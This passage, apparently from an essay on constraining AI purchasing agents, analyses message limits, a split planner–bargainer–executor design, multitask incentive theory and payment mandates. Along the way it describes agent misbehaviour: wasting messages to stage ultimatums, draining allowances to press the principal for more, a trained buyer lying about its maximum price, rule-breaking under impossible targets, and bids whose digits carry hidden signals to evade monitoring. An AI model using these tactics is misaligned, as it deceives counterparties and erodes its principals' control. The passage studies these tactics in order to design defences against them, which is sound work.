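A seller who knows that every message counts toward the agent's limit can weaken the agent by asking unnecessary questions, sending a quote in five parts or requesting the same form twice, because each reply leaves the agent one fewer message for bargaining. The designer could exempt replies from the limit, but then the agent would have a reason to provoke questions and put its arguments in the answers. A separate allowance for replies would be safer. The designer could also reserve a few messages for other suppliers, so that a stalling seller can't use up all the agent's messages.

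A limit on messages may give the agent a reason to waste them. If its last offer works as an ultimatum, an agent seeking the best price can gain by reaching that point quickly. With a limit of 40, it could send 39 pointless messages and then truthfully tell the seller that it has only one left. It would stay within the limit but cause more impact than the purchase requires.

Schelling describes a related tactic, which the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency". An organisation spends its annual budget so early that its need for more money becomes irresistible. Similarly, an agent could use up its message allowance and then ask the principal for more just before the factory runs out of parts. Schelling mentions releasing the budget in portions as one remedy. A purchasing agent, for example, could get ten messages a week instead of 40 at once.

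### How much of the weakness moves to the limits

A seller who can no longer exploit a price threshold can look for the agent's message limit instead. The table compares a satisficer that accepts any price up to $95 with a split agent whose offers are limited but that can still accept the seller's final price. The seller knows the threshold or the limit in every case.

| Situation | Satisficer pays | Split agent pays |
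|---|---|---|
| Three messages, refusing costs the seller nothing | $95 | $99.99 |
| Three messages, each refusal costs the seller $2 | $95 | $94 |
| Twenty messages, each refusal costs the seller $2 | $95 | $60 |
| Six messages, four of them for quotes elsewhere, each refusal costs the seller $2 | $95 | $64 |

In the worst case, the split agent does slightly worse than the satisficer, because it has no threshold to stop it accepting $99.99. This happens when the limit is tight, the seller loses nothing by waiting, and there is no other supplier. Changing only one of these conditions may not be enough to help the agent. If the seller loses nothing by refusing, a limit of twenty messages is no better than a limit of three, and a second supplier helps more than a looser limit.

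These prices are calculated by assuming that both sides reason perfectly, and none of the experiments tested a skilled price maximiser against a seller who knew its message limit. The split still does better when delay hurts the seller or the agent can go elsewhere, because the agent, unlike the satisficer, can use extra messages and rival quotes to get a lower price.

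## Confining hard bargaining to the offer, and the alternatives to it

A split agent can seek a lower price through its messages, its choice of suppliers and its timing, as well as through the amount it offers. Lies, threats and secret agreements all depend on messages and contacts, so a designer can let the agent maximise over the offer alone and give the rest of the work to components that don't maximise.

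### A planner, a bargainer and an executor

Suppose a firm divides the purchase of the machine part between a planner, a bargainer and an executor.

1. The planner, a mild optimiser, asks three approved suppliers for quotes and gets $84, $88 and $92. It picks the supplier that quoted $84 and authorises up to four offers, in whole dollars from $60 to $84.
2. The bargainer tries to get the lowest price. It sees the supplier's prices and its own earlier offers, and its only output is a number. It starts with 62.
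3. Simple software puts the number into a fixed sentence, "We offer $62 for the part, including delivery." It can add a fact from a checked list, such as the $88 quote, which the firm has on file.
4. The supplier asks for $80, the bargainer offers 68, and the supplier comes down to $74. The bargainer outputs 74, which accepts the price.
5. The executor compares the supplier, the part and the price with the planner's authorisation. If they match, it pays. Otherwise it stops and alerts a person.

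Parts of this design already exist. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes a 2024 system by Xia and colleagues in which a fixed program calculates the offers and a language model handles the conversation, and criticizes such systems for taking the strategic decisions away from the language model. That separation is useful to a designer who wants to limit a negotiating agent, even if it is a drawback for anyone training a skilled one. The buyer trained in the paper gives its offer in a separate field, as one of five formal moves. But the same model also writes the messages to the seller, and in one message it falsely claimed that $30 was the most it could pay.

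The bargainer has 25 possible offers, so there are fewer than 400,000 possible sequences of four offers. A 100-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>400</sup> possible forms. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but they include every lie and threat that fits into 100 words. However thoroughly the bargainer searches its 25 numbers, it won't find a lie. Allowing it more impact wouldn't get it a lower price, so the impact limit has a shadow price of zero for this component.

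A component that reads only numbers is also harder to manipulate with words. The journalists who persuaded the newsroom kiosk's agent to give away its stock could not have argued with such a component. However, if a language model extracts the seller's price from an email, a deceptive email can still mislead that model.

A firm that limits its agent to making offers loses any benefit of persuasion. The trained buyer went through a phase of very low offers and failed deals, which the researchers attributed to its lack of arguments to support those offers. A buyer that can't argue may have to make higher opening offers. The experiment didn't include such a buyer, so how much higher is unknown.

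A low price can still do harm under this design. A workshop that sells at a loss can close even if nobody lied to it. The bottom of the authorised range, $60 here, is the only part of the design that protects the supplier from a ruinous price.

### The economic case for separating tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might separate work that is easy to measure from work that is hard to measure. If a school pays teachers for their students' test scores, the teachers have a reason to neglect what the tests leave out, such as creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina passed test answers to her students to improve her own performance rating.

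In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks and earns a commission on the measured result of each. The burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so a higher commission on one task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the lower the commission should be on the task that is easy to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage with no commission.

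For a purchasing agent, price is like the test score, because it doesn't measure honesty or fair treatment of suppliers. With a single agent, the model therefore recommends only a weak reward for a lower price, which supports something like satisficing.

An employer with two workers can do better. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that only one worker should be responsible for each task. One worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, even if they are identical workers. The worker with the easily measured tasks should work harder and earn higher commissions. This arrangement closely resembles pairing a bargainer who is strongly rewarded for price with a planner who is weakly rewarded for everything else.

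The result comes from minimising the cost of getting the work done, which for a list of tasks k is

C(t<sub>1</sub>) + C(t<sub>2</sub>) + (r/2) × Σ<sub>k</sub> α(k)² σ²(k)

C(t) is a worker's cost of total effort t, α(k) is the commission on task k, σ²(k) is the noise in the measure of that task, and r is how much the workers dislike risk. The last term is the extra pay they need for the risk of an unlucky measurement. A high commission on a noisy task makes this extra pay large, so the employer keeps commissions on noisy tasks low.

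Software doesn't need extra pay for taking risks. If r is 0, the last term disappears and the formula gives no reason to group the tasks one way rather than another. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that measurement error could do harm for other reasons. For software, the most likely reason is that a strong reward based on a noisy score trains it to exploit the errors, which is plausible, though their proof doesn't cover this.

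They also warn that an employer can't always separate tasks. A worker making a product can always trade care for speed, so the employer can't make one person responsible for speed and another for care. A negotiator's message has the same problem, because one sentence can both lower the price and deceive the seller. Bargaining over price can be separated from honesty only if the bargainer has no control over the sentence.

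A bargainer with a stronger reward for a low price needs tighter restrictions, because lying helps it get that price and the reward makes lying more attractive. Another of their results would therefore be bad advice here. They find that workers with strong incentives need fewer restrictions. For example, a salesperson on commission can have more freedom to do personal business at work than an official on a fixed wage, because personal business competes with selling and the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to sell.

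Hard bargaining over price can also reduce quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a result by Farrell and Shapiro that a contract fixing the price can be worse than no contract, because it weakens the seller's incentive to supply good quality. A supplier who has agreed to $62 might use cheaper steel. The planner should set the specification before the bargainer negotiates, and someone should inspect the part.

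*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that a person selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, and small errors in describing so many preferences can add up. This also favours separating the bargainer from the planner. The bargainer needs only a preference for a lower price, while the planner has to weigh quality, delivery and reliability, where mistakes about what the principal wants are more likely. Those mistakes should do less damage in a component that doesn't push its objective to an extreme.

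### Where the separation can fail

Even an offer that is only a number can carry a message. If the bargainer could use cents, it would have 2,401 possible offers between $60 and $84, enough to give each word in a 2,000-word list its own offer. In a marketplace that displays bids, two rival buyers could use the last digits to agree which of them stays out of the next purchase. Reid and colleagues list hidden coordination of this kind among the ways agents could evade monitoring. Restricting offers to whole dollars leaves only 25 values, and using software to send them at fixed times prevents the timing from carrying a message.

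The seller can also learn about the buyer from its offers. After offers of $62, $68 and $74, for example, the seller can guess that the next will be $80. A bargainer that lowers its offer after each refusal is implicitly threatening the seller, and the designer can prevent this by forbidding any offer lower than the last.

A checked fact can still mislead if, for example, the $88 quote is for a better part or faster delivery. The other supplier might also have given the quote in confidence. The software therefore has to check that the quote exists, that it is comparable, and that the firm may disclose it.

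A more serious problem arises if the planner and the bargainer are the same language model with different instructions. They then share parameters, so training the model to bargain harder also changes the planner. Hua and colleagues trained a small model separately on six kinds of task, including price negotiation and calendar scheduling, and tested each version on all six. Skills carried over between tasks with a similar structure. Training on a negotiation over several issues helped with nearly all the other tasks, while training on tasks unlike the others helped with none.

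How much the planner changes may therefore depend on how closely its work resembles bargaining, and comparing suppliers' quotes is quite similar. This evidence is indirect, because Hua and colleagues measured how well the agents served their principals, not how ruthless they became. A designer can avoid the problem by using separate models for planning and bargaining. The bargainer may not need a language model, since a program that chooses among 25 numbers can be small enough for a person to check.

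The planner can also undo the separation by choosing which suppliers the bargainer deals with. If the firm scores the planner on the final price, the planner has a reason to pick suppliers that can't refuse, such as a workshop that has to pay wages on Friday. The system would then be searching for the weakest supplier again, even though every message would be true and every offer would be within the range.

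To prevent this, the firm can score the planner on quality and delivery and have it draw three suppliers at random from all that qualify. Like a quantilizer's bound, the random draw limits how often the planner can pick an unusually vulnerable supplier. In the earlier random-quote example, the lowest of three quotes still averaged $70, so the firm keeps much of the benefit of competition. The planner shouldn't choose the price range either, because it could widen the range to make its choice of supplier look successful.

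### What agent payment systems enforce

Firms can get much of the executor from existing payment systems. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires an agent to have two signed authorisations, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay.

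Under AP2, a user who is present signs the final order, while one who will be away signs a set of conditions in advance. In the second case, the agent signs the final order with its own digital key, and the merchant and payment companies check the order against the conditions. AP2 requires them to run these checks in deterministic code, even if they use language models elsewhere, because it treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker.

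AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the available conditions. For the machine part, a firm could authorise one item with a particular product code, from either of two named suppliers, for at most $84, by the end of the month. It could also set a minimum price and, for repeat purchases, cap the number of payments and their total.

The payment company Dakota lets firms cap the amount and number of payments in each period, both per payee and for the agent as a whole. Scheduled payments count towards the caps before the money leaves the account. If every payee has a separate budget, each new payee lets the agent spend more, so Dakota doesn't allow a firm to add one without an overall cap. A designer who limits impact supplier by supplier needs an overall cap for the same reason.

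Spending caps protect the principal's money but don't limit how hard the agent bargains, because a lower price uses less of the cap. An offer of $62 passes every check that an offer of $84 would, unless the firm has set AP2's optional minimum.

AP2 checks the order, not the negotiation that led to it. If the agent got a price of $68 by inventing a quote, the order would still pass. Developers can add new conditions to AP2 by specifying a name, a data format and a method of checking, so in principle someone could add a limit of 40 messages. But whoever checked it would need a record of the messages, which the mandates don't contain.

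AP2 also has one shopping agent handle product search, the order and the purchase. That agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but the current specification doesn't cover this, so a firm that wants a planner to authorise a bargainer has to build that link itself.

The protocol could reveal the firm's price ceiling. The merchant's payment processor receives the conditions on the payment, including the $84 maximum, and a merchant may act as its own processor. By then the merchant has signed the final price, but it would know the ceiling when they bargain again next month. The firm can avoid this by waiting until the bargaining ends and having a person sign a mandate for the exact price.

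### What a slightly worse offer costs

The bargainer in this design still maximises, and it may not need to. Suppose the firm knows only that the seller's cost is between $60 and $100, with every value equally likely, and can make one final offer, p. The seller accepts if its cost is no higher than p, which has a probability of (p − 60)/40. The part is worth $100 to the firm, so its expected gain is

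(100 − p)(p − 60)/40 = 10 − (p − 80)²/40

| Final offer | Chance of a deal | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | 37.5% | $9.38 | $2.81 |
| $80 | 50.0% | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| $85 | 62.5% | $9.38 | $7.81 |
| $90 | 75.0% | $7.50 | $11.25 |

The firm's best offer is $80, but offering $1 more or less loses it only 2.5 cents on average, and offering $5 more or less loses it about 63 cents. Raising the offer from $80 to $85 gains the seller $2.81 on average, mostly because the seller gets $5 more on sales that would have happened anyway. A designer could let the agent make any offer from $75 to $85, and the firm would still get at least 93 per cent of its best expected gain.

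The buyer loses little by making a near-best offer here because it doesn't know the seller's cost. If it knew that the cost was $60 and that the seller would accept any profit, offering $65 instead of $60.01 would waste $4.99. An agent that knows more about its sellers therefore has more to gain from finding the exact best offer.

The best single offer gains the buyer $10, half of the average surplus of $20. In the Amazon experiment, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.77 against a copy of the untrained model and 0.41 against GPT-5.4. The experiment's costs followed a different pattern, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests skilled bargaining may beat a well-chosen fixed offer mainly when the seller is a weak bargainer.

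A strategic seller may also learn how the firm sets its offers. Suppose the firm offers $80 each month but responds to a refusal by offering $90 for the next three months. A seller with a cost of $60 can refuse once, losing $20 of profit, and then collect an extra $30. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, training raised a language-model seller's share of the surplus from 0.05 to 0.70 and its deal rate from 35.5 to 82.8 per cent. Shahidi and colleagues expect that incentives to exploit agents' decision rules will grow as agents become more important in markets.

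### Five alternatives to maximising

**A high aspiration level** for a buyer means a low price threshold. If the seller knows the threshold, it asks for exactly that price whenever its cost allows, so the result is the same as if the buyer had made a final offer at that price. A threshold of $80 gains the buyer $10 on average when the seller's cost is uncertain, compared with $4.38 for a threshold of $95. Much of the loss from satisficing in the original example therefore comes from a badly chosen threshold.

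A demanding price threshold can push an agent to break its impact limits. An agent that has to pay $70 or less can't honestly succeed if the seller's cost is $75, and most of the models that Ling and colleagues gave impossible targets broke a rule. The designer can reduce this pressure by allowing the agent to fail, or by separating the agent's target price from the highest price it may pay. One house buyer in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) has a target of $225,000 but may pay up to $235,000.

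With a **posted price**, the firm announces that it will pay $80 and buys from any qualified supplier. A supplier can't get more by learning the rule, and the agent can't get a better price by lying or sending more messages. The firm needs a rough idea of suppliers' costs, because it gets no part if all the costs are above $80 and overpays if they are all near $60. It also has to check quality, since a supplier can still raise its profit by making a worse part.

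**A fixed sharing rule.** Buyer and seller agree in advance to split the surplus equally, which gives a price of $80 for the machine part. The rule needs the seller's real cost, but the seller has a reason to exaggerate it, since claiming $80 instead of $60 raises the price to $90. The buyer could ask to see the accounts, as in cost-plus contracts, where the buyer pays the supplier's costs plus a fee. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make new market arrangements practical by making it easier to find out people's preferences and enforce agreements. But a seller can still exaggerate its cost, however easy it is to ask.

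**Randomised offers.** An agent that always bargains in the same way is easy to predict. In *LLM Rationalis?*, GPT-4.1-nano opened near the top of its range as a seller regardless of how strong its position was. A buyer can avoid such a pattern by drawing its final offer at random between $75 and $85. This gains $9.79 on average, only 21 cents less than the best offer. But it helps only if a refusal ends the purchase. If the buyer draws a new offer the next day, a seller that loses nothing by waiting can refuse until the offer is close to $85.

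**Strategic delegation.** The firm gives its delegate a tougher goal than its own, for example by telling it that the part is worth only $80. If the delegate and the seller split the surplus they see, the price is $70 instead of $80, and the principal gains $30 instead of $20. When the seller's cost is uncertain, a delegate that values the part at v gains the principal an average of

(v − 60) − 3(v − 60)²/160

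This is $10 if the delegate knows the true value of $100. It peaks at $13.33 if the firm tells the delegate that the part is worth about $87, although a third of purchases then fail.

Strategic delegation works through commitment, as a visible price ceiling does, and it can prevent a deal in the same way if both sides use it. The delegate is also still a maximiser, so giving it a tougher goal doesn't make it less willing to lie for a lower price.

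| Design | How a seller can exploit it | What the designer has to know | Pressure on the impact limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High aspiration level | Ask for exactly the threshold | Rough range of sellers' costs | None once a price qualifies, strong if none can |
| Posted price | Supply worse quality | Rough range of sellers' costs | None |
| Fixed sharing rule | Exaggerate its cost | The seller's actual cost | None if the agent only applies the rule |
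| Randomised offers | Wait for a higher draw | Rough range of sellers' costs | None |
| Strategic delegation | Use a tough delegate too | Range of costs and the seller's likely response | As strong as for any other maximiser |
| Confined bargainer | Wait for the last offer | The value of the part | Little, if the firm doesn't score the planner on price |

These entries follow from the definitions and calculations, and no experiment has compared the six designs. The posted price puts the least pressure on the limits, but it can't take advantage of a seller who would accept less. A firm can combine it with the confined bargainer by capping the authorised range at $80 and letting the bargainer try $62 and $68 first. If the seller knows the rule and loses nothing by waiting, the firm pays $80, whereas the plain split agent with three messages paid $99.99 in the same position. The $80 cap is still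 a kind of aspiration level, because the bargainer will accept $80 if it can't do better, and the firm goes without the part if the seller's cost is above $80.
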